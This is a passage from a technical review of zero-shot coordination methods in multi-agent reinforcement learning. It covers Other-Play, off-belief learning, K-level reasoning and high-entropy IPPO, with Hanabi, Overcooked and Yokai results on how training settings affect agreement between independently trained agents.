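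Other-Play doesn't favour either rule, "repeat" or "switch". Each agent keeps its labels for the whole episode, so both rules mean the same thing under any relabelling, and both maximise the Other-Play objective. But a player who repeats and a partner who switches always fail after a first-round match, and their expected score is −0.5. If half of all runs learn each rule, the average cross-play score is 0, which is no better than guessing in both rounds. Treutlein and colleagues trained Other-Play agents on this game and found that separate runs learned incompatible rules.

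Their remedy is a tie-breaking function, which ranks the best strategies so that every party keeps the same one. The function can pick the strategy whose actions are most strongly correlated over time, which is "repeat". For games without an obvious criterion, they used the scoring network with random weights that all parties share. Before scoring a game, the program renumbers its states, actions and observations in order of first appearance, so the ranking doesn't depend on how any party labeled them.

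Each party needs several candidates because a single run may not find the strategy that the function ranks highest. Suppose each run learns "repeat" or "switch" with equal probability, and the function always ranks the same one higher. Expected cross-play is 0 with one candidate per party, 0.125 with two, 0.38 with four and 0.49 with eight. Treutlein and colleagues used up to 32 candidates and came close to the maximum of 0.5.

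A tie-breaking function can't help if the right policy isn't among the candidates. Treutlein and colleagues built a second game in which player 1 has an extra task, so the players are no longer interchangeable. After a mismatch, the Other-Play solution is for one particular player to switch levers while the other stays put. Which player should switch is arbitrary, so Treutlein and colleagues would prefer agents that guess again. But guessing scores lower on the Other-Play objective, so Other-Play doesn't produce them.

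Such ties let the implementation affect the outcome. "Repeat" and "switch" have identical Other-Play values, so the choice between them must depend on something else, such as the initial weights, the architecture or the way agents explore. If new networks in one codebase are slightly more likely to repeat their last action, every seed might learn "repeat", and inter-seed cross-play would look perfect. Another team's code might have the opposite bias and produce agents that always switch. Wolski and colleagues tested Other-Play across implementations in 2026. The tie-breaking remedy depends on implementation even more directly, because both teams need exactly the same scoring network.

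The importance of such ties in Hanabi is less clear. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that these ties may explain why Other-Play without the auxiliary task scored more than 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play. The "fifth card" convention fits that explanation. But adding the auxiliary task cut the gap to 2 points without any explicit tie-breaking. The task may have broken ties by accident, or it may have just helped the agents learn better.

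### Choosing the symmetries

Other-Play can remove only the conventions covered by its list of symmetries, and an engineer can easily overlook a symmetry. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports a cross-play score of 116.8 for Other-Play in an OvercookedV2 kitchen where only one cook knows the recipe. Gessler and colleagues had reported 47 in the same kitchen, although both teams relabelled only the two ingredients.

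Benintendi and colleagues attribute the improvement to how the agents see the kitchen. They centred each agent's view on the agent, whereas the original version placed it inside a fixed map of the whole kitchen, with zeros everywhere else. With the fixed map, agents had developed further conventions tied to particular positions, which relabelling the ingredients did not affect. The researchers warn against comparing the two scores directly. Their Other-Play agents also did little better than ordinary IPPO agents with the same centred view, which scored 104.2 in cross-play. With 12 seeds and standard errors of 11 and 18 points, that difference could easily be due to chance. So in this kitchen, how observations were presented may have mattered more than Other-Play.

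Sometimes removing the conventions leaves agents with nothing to coordinate on. Benintendi and colleagues also designed a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five. Agents trained by self-play always matched their own partners but matched unfamiliar partners no more often than chance. Agents trained with Other-Play, which relabelled both the colours and the positions of the cards, matched no more often than chance even with their own partners.

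The paper's own method, MATE, gives each agent a map of what its partner's network is attending to, and extra training encourages the two to attend to the same object. MATE agents picked the same card 82 per cent of the time when paired with partners they had not trained with. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Other-Play, whose agents had no such map. MATE would also be hard to use between agents from different firms, since each agent needs access to its partner's attention in a form it can read.

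### Off-belief learning

Other-Play lets agents keep any convention that still works after relabelling. Off-belief learning starts agents with no conventions and then adds some in a controlled way.

In self-play, the meaning of a signal and the best time to send it depend on each other. Off-belief learning removes this circular dependence by fixing how agents interpret past actions. The engineer chooses a policy π₀, usually one that picks actions at random, then trains a new policy, π₁, to act as well as possible assuming that everyone has followed π₀ up to now and will follow π₁ from now on.

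Let h be what an agent has seen and done so far, and let w be a complete account of the game up to that point, including what the agent couldn't see. The agent's belief, P(w | h, π₀), is the probability of w given h if π₀ had chosen all the past actions. The value of an action a is

Q(h, a) = Σ P(w | h, π₀) · [ reward for a in w + expected later return under π₁ ],

summed over every possible w. The new policy then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

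exp( Q(h, a) / T ),

where T is a setting called the temperature. At a low temperature, the agent almost always takes the action with the highest value.

In the cat/dog game, a random Alice would signal "on" equally often for a cat and a dog, so when Bob sees the light on, he still believes either pet is equally likely. A guess is worth ½ · 10 − ½ · 10 = 0, so he bails out for 1. If Alice removes the wall, he can see the pet and his guess is worth 10. For Alice, signalling and bailing out are each worth 1, while removing the wall is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so she removes it, as she would at any cost below 9. In the original version of the game, removing the wall cost 5. Hu and colleagues trained ten runs of off-belief learning on that version, and the first-level agents earned 5 both with their own partners and with partners from other runs.

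### Why the solution is unique in theory

Hu and colleagues proved that off-belief learning has exactly one solution for any given π₀ and any temperature above 0. The belief depends only on π₀, so it stays the same while π₁ learns. At the last move, there is no later return to consider, so the belief and the rules of the game determine the value of each action, and those values determine π₁. This fixes what will happen after the second-to-last move, so π₁ is determined there too, and so on back to the start. If two actions have the same value, the formula gives them the same probability, so the random seed doesn't affect which one the policy favors. In principle, all runs should reach the same policy whatever their initial weights or learning rate.

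The argument requires players to move one at a time. If they act simultaneously in a one-step game, off-belief learning is the same as self-play and could settle on any of the matching choices. Hu and colleagues suggest putting simultaneous moves in a fixed order and hiding each move until all players have acted. The second player then assumes that the first followed π₀. Hu and colleagues note that the order can change the resulting policy.

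A training method can lead every run to the same policy and still score poorly. Suppose the players in the ten-lever game move in a fixed order. The second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, so she expects 0.10 from each lever that pays 1 and 0.09 from the odd lever. At a low temperature, she picks among the nine levers that pay 1 with equal probability. The first player's best response is to do the same. Agents from separate runs would follow the same policy, but they would earn about 0.11 on average, compared with 0.9 for Other-Play.

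### Belief models and levels in Hanabi

Hanabi has too many possible histories to calculate the beliefs exactly, so Hu and colleagues trained a neural network, the belief model, to estimate them. It learns from games played by π₀ to predict a player's own cards, one at a time from oldest to newest, based on everything she has seen.

They then trained π₁ with imagined games. On each turn, the program draws a possible hand from the belief model and copies the game, giving the player that hand. It plays her chosen action in the copy, and her partner responds according to π₁. The agent learns how good the action was from the rewards and estimated future return in the copy. The real game continues separately and provides the next situation to learn from. Hu and colleagues add that giving the beliefs to self-play agents as an extra input wouldn't have the same effect, because the agents would still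 develop conventions.

When π₀ is random, the level-1 policy π₁ can use only what hints literally reveal. Training level 2 repeats the procedure with π₁ as the new π₀, and each further level builds on the one below in the same way. Level-2 agents can infer, for instance, that a partner who passed up an apparently good action probably knew a reason not to take it. The table gives average two-player scores over five seeds, with Other-Play on the same network for comparison.

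| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 |

Agents with no conventions scored almost 21 points. By level 4, off-belief learning nearly matched Other-Play in self-play and beat it by 2 points in cross-play. With three players, it beat Other-Play by more in cross-play, scoring 23.02 against 17.36.

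But the gap between self-play and cross-play grew at each level, from 0.07 points at level 1 to 0.34 at level 4. The theory predicts no gap, so small training errors probably accumulate. In the cat/dog game, for example, level-1 Alice nearly always removes the wall, so the next level has very few examples of her signalling. If the light happened to be on slightly more often for cats in one run, Bob may learn that "on" means cat, and Alice can then exploit this. In another run, the imbalance may go the other way. Hu and colleagues found that higher levels did diverge between runs in this game, and they blame noise in rarely visited situations. They suggest a higher temperature or stronger regularisation, but an engineer would have to choose these settings.

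Off-belief learning prevents agents from inventing private interpretations of past actions. The engineer still chooses the starting policy, π₀, though in theory any π₀ that ignores private information gives the same level-1 policy. The engineer also chooses the temperature, the belief model, the order of simultaneous moves, the underlying learner and the number of levels. Hu and colleagues used a form of Q-learning, for example, while Forkel and colleagues later built a version on IPPO. Fukushima and Puphal found that mixed pairs of level-1 and level-5 agents scored worse than pairs of level-1 agents, so if two teams used off-belief learning but stopped at different levels, their agents could still misinterpret each other's actions.

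### Other specialised methods

K-level reasoning also builds levels from a random policy, but it trains each level to play well with the level below and assumes that the partner will stay at that level for the whole game. Trajectory diversity (Lupu and colleagues, 2021) trains a varied population of agents together with one agent that must play well with all of them, so that this agent meets more situations in training. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich and colleagues, 2022) builds a game's symmetries into the network, so that relabelling its input relabels its output in the same way. Engineers can also apply this method to agents that are already trained. In 2025, Muglich and colleagues proposed an algorithm that learns a game's symmetries for use in Other-Play. Forkel and colleagues caution that the learned symmetries are only approximate and that the algorithm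 may miss some.

Each of these methods leaves some choices open. An equivariant network rules out conventions that break the listed symmetries, but still allows ones like "every colour hint means play your fifth card". Learning the symmetries means engineers don't have to list them, but two teams might learn different sets. Trajectory diversity makes an agent less dependent on one partner's habits, but the engineer has to decide how large and varied the population should be.

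K-level reasoning fixes the partner an agent learns to play with, which limits what it can discover. In the cat/dog game, a level-1 Alice expects a random Bob. If he guesses "cat", guesses "dog" or bails out with equal probability, a signal is worth (10 − 10 + 1)/3, or about 0.33. Removing the wall is worth 3 points less, because this Bob ignores what he sees, so Alice bails out for 1 point. Hu and colleagues tested a closely related method, cognitive hierarchies, in which each level trains with a mixture of all lower levels. The level-1 agents bailed out, and higher levels went straight to arbitrary signalling codes that earned 10 with some partners and −10 with others.

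K-level reasoning also doesn't specify when to train each level. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, compared two schedules with five levels each. In sequential training, they trained each level for 24 hours and froze it before starting the next. In synchronous training, they trained all the levels at once for 24 hours, so each level practised with a partner that was still changing. The average cross-play score at level 5 was 17.17 with sequential training and 22.14 with synchronous training. When they also trained an agent to play well with all the levels, the cross-play score rose to 23.29.

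The sequential agents had adapted too closely to one fixed partner. A level-5 agent scored 22.77 with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. It lost all its lives in about 20 per cent of games with agents from other runs and in 0.4 per cent of games with its own partner. Synchronous level-5 agents scored 23.47 with their own level-4 partners and 23.16 with those from other runs. Cui and colleagues explain that a changing partner exposes the agent to more situations and gives it less reason to infer fine detail from the partner's actions.

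The usual comparison of self-play and cross-play would not have revealed this problem. K-level agents never train with copies of themselves, so even their self-play score comes from an unfamiliar pairing. The sequential level-5 agents averaged 16.97 in self-play and 17.17 in cross-play, which on the usual reading looks like perfect agreement between runs.

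## How much do the entropy bonus and other settings change agreement between runs?

Other-Play and off-belief learning both modify self-play so that separate runs agree. In two-player Hanabi, ordinary IPPO does slightly better than either of them if its entropy coefficient α is 0.05 instead of 0.01. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues report this result, along with a theorem that partly explains it, in *High entropy leads to symmetry equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2026), the revised version of their 2025 paper.

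### The theorem

The theorem is about policies stored as a table. For every history h and action a, the table holds an adjustable number θ(a | h), and the policy turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax formula,

π(a | h) = exp(θ(a | h)) / Σ exp(θ(b | h)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Equal numbers give an even choice, and a larger number makes its action more likely.

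Training pushes the table in the direction that raises the expected return, plus α times the direction that raises the entropy at each history. Forkel and colleagues proved that every Dec-POMDP has a finite entropy threshold. For any α above it, the push vanishes at exactly one table, and training reaches that table from any starting point. The resulting policy is symmetry-equivariant, which means that relabelling it by any symmetry of the game leaves it unchanged. So it contains no arbitrary choice between equivalent options, and the random seed has no effect on where training ends. "Training" here means following the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. (Forkel and colleagues have withdrawn an earlier claim that also covered noisy steps of ordinary size.)

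The proof starts from the condition for the push to vanish. At every history, the policy must satisfy

π(a | h) proportional to exp( Q(h, a) / α ),

where Q(h, a) is the expected return of action a if everyone otherwise follows the current policy. Off-belief learning uses a formula of the same shape, with the temperature T in place of α. But here Q depends on what the partners currently do, so the circular dependence that off-belief learning removes is still present and allows several solutions. A large α weakens it, because dividing by α shrinks the differences between actions and keeps both players close to random. Neither player then responds much to a small habit in the other.

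The argument has three steps. First, without rewards, only the entropy bonus acts, and the only solution is to make every action equally likely everywhere. Second, the rewards are added back with the small weight 1/α. By the implicit function theorem, a standard result on how solutions move when an equation changes slightly, the solution shifts a little, remains the only one in its neighbourhood and still attracts nearby tables. Third, tables that start far away can't get stuck there. Returns in a finite game have an upper limit, so if some θ is extreme enough, the entropy push outweighs the reward push and moves it back into the neighbourhood.

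Relabelling a solution by a symmetry of the game produces another solution. Since there is only one solution, the relabelled policy must be the same as the original, so the policy is symmetric.

The theorem doesn't give a usable value for the threshold in a game like Hanabi, so Forkel and colleagues look for it by experiment, training several seeds at each α and raising α until self-play and cross-play scores agree. The proof also doesn't extend to neural networks, where changing one weight alters the policy at many histories at once.

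### A game with three actions

Forkel and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions at the same time. Both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Partner picks first | Partner picks second | Partner picks third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player picks first | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Player picks second | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Player picks third | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In self-play, players can score 2 by settling on either the first or the second action. Players from runs that settled on different actions score −2 together, so if runs split evenly, the average cross-play score is 0. The third action gives a score of 1 whatever the partner does.

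Suppose one player becomes slightly more likely to pick the first action than the second, by a difference d. The first action is then worth 4d more than the second to her partner. If each of the two actions starts with probability q, the formula above gives a difference of about (4q/α) · d in the partner's choices. When 4q/α is greater than 1, the partner's difference is larger than d and the two players push each other towards a convention, but when it is less than 1, the difference shrinks to zero.

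At the tipping point, q is about 0.27, so the threshold is at α ≈ 1.10. Below the threshold, at α = 1.0, the formula has two stable solutions. One gives the three actions probabilities of 0.48, 0.11 and 0.41, and the other swaps the first two. Above it, at α = 1.2, the formula has only one solution, with probabilities of 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44. Forkel and colleagues plotted the training objective at both values to show this change. They also trained five seeds at each of six values of α from 0.4 to 1.4.

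The policy at α = 1.2 treats the first two actions alike, but two players who follow it average only 0.69 because they often choose randomly between those actions and clash. Greedification fixes this by making the trained agent always take its most probable action, or choose evenly among several that tie. Both players then pick the third action and earn 1 every time, which is the best a symmetry-equivariant policy can do here. Greedification can't introduce a preference between equivalent actions, since their equal probabilities make them tie. It also doesn't fix a run trained with too little entropy. At α = 1.0, the greedified agents pick the first or second action depending on the seed, so they still fail to coordinate with one another.

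### The form of the entropy bonus

Most PPO programs apply the entropy bonus to each history separately. The bonus pushes the agent to act more randomly in its current situation, but gives an action no credit for leading to situations where the agent could act randomly later. The maximum-entropy objective, another common form of entropy regularisation, gives that credit by adding entropy to the reward, and the theorem does not hold for this objective.

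Forkel and colleagues show why by adding a round to the three-action game. If the first round pays 2, both players then choose among ten dummy actions that pay nothing but can add up to about 4.6 in entropy for the two players together. A pair that mixes evenly over the three actions reaches the extra round in two games out of nine, for a total entropy of about 3.2. A pair that always picks the first action reaches it every time and gets the full 4.6. Raising α therefore strengthens the incentive to settle on a convention, and the first and second actions work equally well as that convention.

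Two implementations could both fit the description "policy gradient method with high entropy regularisation" even though the guarantee holds for only one of them.

### Hanabi

For two-player Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues trained four seeds at each of ten values of α, from 0.01 to 0.10. With a standard LSTM network, cross-play scores were highest at 0.05. Because the best of ten settings may have scored highest partly by chance, they trained four new seeds at 0.05 and reported the scores from those.

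They also used a "public-private" LSTM, whose memory receives only what all players can see. The teammates' cards go through a separate part of the network that has no memory. Off-belief learning uses the same design for choosing actions. The table gives average self-play and cross-play scores after greedification. "High α" means 0.08 with five players and 0.05 otherwise.

| Training | 2 players, SP / XP | 3 players, SP / XP | 4 players, SP / XP | 5 players, SP / XP |
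|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO, α = 0.01 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.09 / 0.32 |
| IPPO, high α | 24.48 / 24.45 | 24.48 / 24.28 | 24.34 / 24.10 | 23.32 / 21.27 |
| IPPO, high α, public-private LSTM | 24.49 / 24.46 | 24.66 / 24.55 | 24.55 / 24.30 | 23.73 / 23.59 |
| Off-belief learning, own version | 24.35 / 24.30 | 24.48 / 24.47 | not trained | not trained |

With four players and α at 0.01, agents that play almost perfectly with their own team score 0.31 with partners from other runs. With α at 0.05, agents score about 24 with either kind of partner. Adding players makes the test harder, because every member of a mixed team comes from a different run and has to interpret several unfamiliar partners. This may be why the low-α scores fall so steeply from two players to four.

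The higher α lowers self-play scores only slightly, by 0.03 points with two players and about a quarter of a point with three or four on the standard LSTM. Small gaps between self-play and cross-play remain with three or more players, which Forkel and colleagues take as a sign that α was slightly below the threshold. The network also matters with five players, where the public-private LSTM raised the cross-play score from 21.27 to 23.59 at the same α.

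*Off-Team Learning*, by Cui, Hu and colleagues, refined off-belief learning and set the previous two-player cross-play record of 24.30. High-entropy IPPO beats that record by 0.15 points, and beats the off-belief learning agents that Forkel and colleagues trained by about the same margin. With three players, off-belief learning scores above IPPO with one network and below IPPO with the other. These differences are small compared with the 9 points that separate α = 0.01 from α = 0.05. The practical advantage of high entropy is simplicity, since it needs no belief model or list of symmetries. A single off-belief run took more than 240 hours on one graphics processor, at level 6 for two players or level 4 for three, compared with more than 40 hours for a two-player IPPO run.

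The size of the low-α gap is much less certain than it appears from the table. The same paper also reports a separate experiment on λ_GAE, in which two-player IPPO agents averaged 24.18 in self-play and 22.78 in cross-play under settings that appear identical (α at 0.01, λ_GAE at 0.9, an LSTM, four seeds). The gap was 9 points in one set of runs and 1.4 in the other. Either results at low α vary enormously between batches of four seeds, or the two experiments differed in some other way. At α = 0.05, their cross-play scores were nearly the same, at 24.45 and 24.48.

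An α of 0.05 also may not mean the same thing in another program. In the formula above, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving α, so the strength of a given α depends on how the engineer scores the game. It also depends on which steps the program averages over. Only one Hanabi player acts at a time, but the program records a step for the waiting players as well. Forkel and colleagues exclude those empty steps from both the main objective and the entropy bonus, because including them would divide both by the number of players. If a four-player program excluded them from the main objective but not from the bonus, an α of 0.05 would act like 0.0125, close to the value that produced a cross-play score of 0.31.

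### The value estimate

IPPO's critic can also break symmetries. Suppose two hints are equally good, but by chance in training the critic predicts 0.1 points more after the red hint than after the blue one. With γ = 1, a fraction 1 − λ_GAE of this error enters the hint's estimated advantage. The red hint therefore looks 0.1 points better at λ_GAE = 0 and 0.01 points better at 0.9, while at 1 the error cancels.

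How much the error matters then depends on α. With an apparent advantage of 0.05 points for red, the agent chooses red about 150 times as often as blue at α = 0.01, 2.7 times as often at α = 0.05, and 1.6 times as often at α = 0.10. These figures come from the formula for tables, so they are a rough guide to a neural network. Once an agent prefers one hint, its partner can start to attach a meaning to it. In another run, the critic may have erred in favour of blue instead.

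Forkel and colleagues tested this in two-player Hanabi by varying λ_GAE at three values of α, with four seeds for each combination.

| λ_GAE | α = 0.01, SP / XP | α = 0.05, SP / XP | α = 0.10, SP / XP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 22.75 / 18.04 | 22.45 / 20.09 | 22.12 / 20.99 |
| 0.50 | 24.43 / 5.58 | 24.43 / 7.94 | 24.16 / 22.13 |
| 0.80 | 24.41 / 14.36 | 24.51 / 16.18 | 24.35 / 24.32 |
| 0.90 | 24.18 / 22.78 | 24.47 / 24.48 | 24.14 / 24.13 |
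| 0.95 | 24.16 / 22.59 | 24.31 / 24.23 | 14.99 / 14.99 |
| 1.00 | 23.52 / 23.14 | 14.96 / 14.96 | 10.07 / 10.07 |

In the column for α = 0.05, changing λ_GAE from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the self-play score by 0.04 points but lowers the cross-play score by more than 8. An engineer who tunes by self-play alone, which is the usual practice, would pick 0.8 without seeing the drop in cross-play. With α at 0.10, the same change is harmless.

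Setting λ_GAE too high causes a different problem. Without the critic's smoothing, the advantage estimates are noisier, and agents trained with a strong entropy bonus as well learn little. At α = 0.05 and λ_GAE = 1, they score 14.96 in both self-play and cross-play, about 60 per cent of a full score.

The critic's bias doesn't explain the whole pattern. If it did, cross-play would be worst at λ_GAE = 0, where the agents rely on the critic most, but it is far worse at 0.5 for the two lower values of α. Self-play is about 2 points lower at 0 than at 0.5, so perhaps the agents trained at 0 learned simpler strategies with fewer private meanings. The middle rows are also very noisy, and the paper gives standard errors of 8.08 and 9.60 points for the two lowest cross-play scores. Averages of scores between 0 and 25 over four seeds can't have standard errors that large, so these are probably standard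 deviations. That much spread would fit a mixture of pairs that cooperate well and pairs that fail almost completely.

### Memory

Forkel and colleagues repeated the sweep over α with memoryless feedforward networks, which were more likely to break symmetries than the LSTM networks. Lauffer and colleagues had earlier noticed that an α of 0.05 gave better cross-play than 0.01 in reduced versions of Hanabi with three or four colours. They thought the smaller game or their memoryless networks might be causing the effect. The results in full Hanabi with LSTMs make both explanations unlikely.

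This finding fits poorly with Bard and colleagues' guess that limited memory helped their Rainbow runs agree. The two sets of agents differed in much more than memory, and the other suggested cause, Rainbow's very random early play, fits the entropy results better. A more speculative possibility is that feedforward agents may even have more reason to form conventions, because they can't reason from what their partners did several turns ago and attaching a private meaning to the latest hint is one of the few ways they can convey extra information.

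Memory affects how well agents learn Yokai in the first place. Before their cross-implementation test, Wolski and colleagues trained Other-Play agents with GRU, LSTM and feedforward networks. Both recurrent types did far better in self-play than the feedforward agents, which were too weak to be worth pairing.

### Partners trained with different values of α

Two firms that both trained with high entropy probably wouldn't choose exactly the same α. Forkel and colleagues examined this case by pairing all 40 two-player Hanabi agents of each architecture with one another, with α ranging from 0.01 to 0.10. Agents trained with different values cooperated well if both values were high enough and not too far apart.

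The theory gives a reason to expect this. Above the threshold, the single solution moves smoothly as α changes, so similar values produce similar policies. Greedification removes most of the remaining difference, because two greedified agents act differently only where their most probable actions differ. In the three-action game, greedified agents choose the third action at every α above 1.10. Hanabi has so many situations that a larger change in α will alter the preferred action in some of them. Below the threshold, there is no single solution, and agents often fail even with partners trained at their own α.

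Firms could therefore agree on a procedure instead of a precise number. For example, each could raise α until its own seeds score as well with each other as with themselves. This is closer to the high-level ideas that Treutlein and colleagues allow the parties to share, and it avoids the problems that reward scales and averaging cause for a fixed number. But the experiment varied α within one program, so it doesn't show that two firms following such a procedure with different code would end up close enough together.

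### Overcooked

Forkel and colleagues ran a similar sweep in Overcooked, training ten seeds at each of ten values of α, with λ_GAE set to 0.8. As in Hanabi, cross-play scores rose to match self-play scores as α increased. For the Cramped Room kitchen, they also trained 16 seeds per value and compared agents before and after greedification. Higher α closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in both cases, and the agents scored higher after greedification.

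Cramped Room is an easy test, since the self-play agents that Gessler and colleagues trained there already cooperated across seeds. In Overcooked generally, symmetry may be only part of the reason that entropy helps. A partner who often acts at random leads the agent into many unusual situations, as a randomly acting Alice did for Bob in the Button Game. Some of the improvement could come from this wider practice rather than from a change in conventions, and the sweep can't separate the two effects.

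### Where high entropy fails

Agreement between runs is only useful if the policy they agree on is good. Forkel and colleagues give two small games in which it isn't. In one, the players earn 3 if both pick the first action, 3 if both pick the second, 2 if both pick the third, and nothing otherwise. The best symmetry-equivariant policy is for both to pick the third action and earn 2, as in the game with the odd lever. High-entropy training doesn't find this policy, because with a nearly random partner the first and second actions each earn more on average than the third. Those two actions end up tied for the highest probability, so the greedified agents choose between them at random and average 1.5. A high α prevents the agents from breaking a symmetry, but they don't learn to use the symmetry to find the option that stands out.

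High-entropy training fails in another way in the cat/dog game. When the penalty for removing the wall is 3, this training followed by greedification finds the right policy, in which Alice removes the wall and the team earns 7 points. When the penalty is 8, removing the wall is still better than bailing out, since it earns 10 − 8 = 2 points instead of 1, but agents trained above the threshold no longer learn to do it.

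The formula for tables shows why. In this game the threshold is at an α of roughly 8, where Bob still acts so randomly that, after seeing the pet, he guesses right only 71 per cent of the time. He guesses wrong 6 per cent of the time and otherwise bails out, for an average of about 6.8 points. If removing the wall deducts 3 points, Alice is left with 3.8, which is clearly better than bailing out. An 8-point deduction leaves her with −1.2, so she learns to bail out instead. Greedification then makes Bob reliable, but Alice has already adapted to his unreliability during training. With the 8-point deduction, she would start to prefer removing the wall only at an α below about 4, where training can already settle on either of the two signalling codes, so no value of α gives the right answer.

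A similar problem occurs in Yokai, a full-sized game. Forkel and colleagues used a nine-card version with a memory aid for the agents. When α was high enough for all seeds to reach the same policy, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed, but only because the agents had learned so little. The shared policy was extremely poor even after greedification.

Some features of Yokai make this unsurprising. Ruhdorfer and colleagues put the number of possible actions at roughly 1,000 to 3,000, though only some are legal at any moment. Most of the score comes from ending the game early, while hint cards are still unused, but the team wins only if every colour is already grouped. A very random player will often end the game at the wrong moment and waste the team's progress. Hints are also harder to interpret literally than in Hanabi, because a hint card may show several colours and the rules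 allow a player to put it on a card of a colour it doesn't show. An agent without conventions therefore learns less from them.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that Other-Play and off-belief learning, like high entropy, left a gap between self-play and cross-play in Yokai, and that the methods that did best in Hanabi were not the best in Yokai. More entropy can still help in this game, as Wolski and colleagues found that Other-Play agents with an α of 0.05 did better in self-play than those with 0.01, for all three types of network. The bonus helps agents explore at first, but the higher values that would be needed for full agreement do harm.

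Benintendi and colleagues tried high-entropy IPPO on three more tasks, and for each they picked the α with the best cross-play score from a wide sweep. In Level-Based Foraging, where two agents must arrive at the same apple to collect it, both self-play and cross-play scores were higher than with ordinary IPPO, but self-play scored higher than cross-play at every α. In the OvercookedV2 kitchen where only one cook knows the recipe, the α with the best self-play score gave 208.6 in self-play and 120.6 in cross-play. Cross-play matched self-play only at values of α where self-play scored very poorly. The best cross-play score in the sweep was 125.3, against 104.2 for ordinary IPPO, but that difference is well within the noise for 12 seeds.

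The clearest failure was in the five-card matching game, where cross-play never rose above chance even when Benintendi and colleagues raised α to 100,000. At high values, agents that still chose randomly also stopped matching their own partners. This is expected from the theorem, since the only policy without an arbitrary preference is to choose evenly among the five cards. But greedified agents kept a gap between self-play and cross-play at every value of α tested. This is probably because a trained network never gives five cards exactly equal probabilities, and greedification turns the tiny remaining preference into a fixed rule that the agent's own partner shares but a partner from another run doesn't.

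## What is known about learning rate and batch size?

No published study appears to have trained cooperative agents at several learning rates or batch sizes and reported cross-play for each combination. Forkel and colleagues kept both settings fixed within each game while they varied α and λ_GAE. Wolski and colleagues came closest. They varied eight details, including the number of minibatches and the learning-rate schedule, but not the starting learning rate. The reasons to expect these settings to affect cross-play come mostly from research on how single networks train.

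### How noise could choose a convention

Every update contains some error, which is larger when the batch is small and moves the policy further when the learning rate is high.

Suppose again that two robots meet head-on, and that robot 1 swerves left 50 per cent of the time and robot 2 51 per cent. If the program compares each result with an average result of ½, robot 1's estimate from each meeting is +1 when robot 2 swerves left and −1 when it swerves right. These estimates average 0.02, the true rate, but each one is almost pure noise. With 100 meetings in a batch, the first update points the wrong way about 40 per cent of the time. With 10,000 meetings, that falls to about 2 per cent.

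A wrong update does more damage at a high learning rate. The typical error in a batch of 100 is 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.5, this error lowers robot 1's probability of swerving left by 0.05. That outweighs its partner's slight bias toward swerving left, so the pair will probably end up always swerving right. At a learning rate of 0.01, the same error moves the probability by 0.001, and later batches can correct it.

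*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a formula for the strength of this noise in supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of N examples:

g ≈ εN / B,

where ε is the learning rate and B the size of the minibatch. Doubling the learning rate therefore adds as much noise as halving the minibatch. *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017) applies the same idea to schedules: lowering the learning rate during training reduces the noise, and so does raising the batch size instead. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of N examples, so only the ratio ε/B carries over, and only roughly.

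Noise can also affect which solution a network reaches. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) found that a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size led to wider minima, which are solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed the noise to see how sensitive training is without it. They copied a network, changed as little as one weight in the copy, and trained both on the same data in the same order. A change made early in training led the two networks to different solutions, but the same change had much less effect later. They also cite earlier work in which lower learning rates and larger batches made training less sensitive to noise.

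None of these experiments involved agents that coordinate. Two networks with different weights can also behave the same way, for example if they have the same neurons in a different order. The idea that learning rate and batch size select conventions is therefore a hypothesis.

Even if it is right, reducing the noise would not necessarily make runs agree. In the robot game, random initial weights lean left in half of all runs and right in the other half. With little noise, each run follows its initial lean, and with a lot of noise, it goes whichever way the early batches happen to push it. Half of the runs end up swerving left in either case, so the average cross-play score is the same. Similarly, for Hanabi conventions that depend on particular colours, versions that differ only in which colours they use are equally likely at any learning rate, as long as the program's random choices don't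 favour any colour.

The noise could matter more when the conventions are not relabelled copies of each other. One convention might tolerate a partner's mistakes better than another, and noisy training might favour it in almost every run, much as it favours wide minima. Two firms could then each find that their own agents coordinate perfectly across seeds, but one firm's agents would fail when paired with the other's because the firms trained with different amounts of noise. Nobody seems to have tested this.

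*Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) comes close to addressing the noise question in very small games. It reports IPPO training with 100 seeds on each of the 21 structurally distinct two-by-two games without a conflict of interest, and tracks the sampling error in the players' joint actions. The results show how often training succeeds, but not whether separate runs choose the same actions.

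### What the entropy theorem implies

Forkel and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect learning rate and batch size to matter less when α is high. Above the entropy threshold, the gradient is zero at only one policy. If training converges, it must converge to that policy, so the learning rate should not affect which convention is learned. Below the threshold, there can be several policies that training could converge to, and step size and noise could help determine which one it reaches.

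The theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training, with its noisy steps of finite size, will converge. Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part of their claim after finding a mistake in how their proof constructed a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the solution that training reliably reduces. They still conjecture that the result is true.

Even when training has only one solution, too large a step size can move it away from that solution, so step size needs its own proof. For example, with two actions, no rewards and nearly equal probabilities, each step multiplies the imbalance between the actions by about 1 − ηα/2, where η is the step size. The imbalance shrinks if ηα is below 4, but above 4 each step overshoots by more than the last. At ordinary values of α, that would take an extremely large step.

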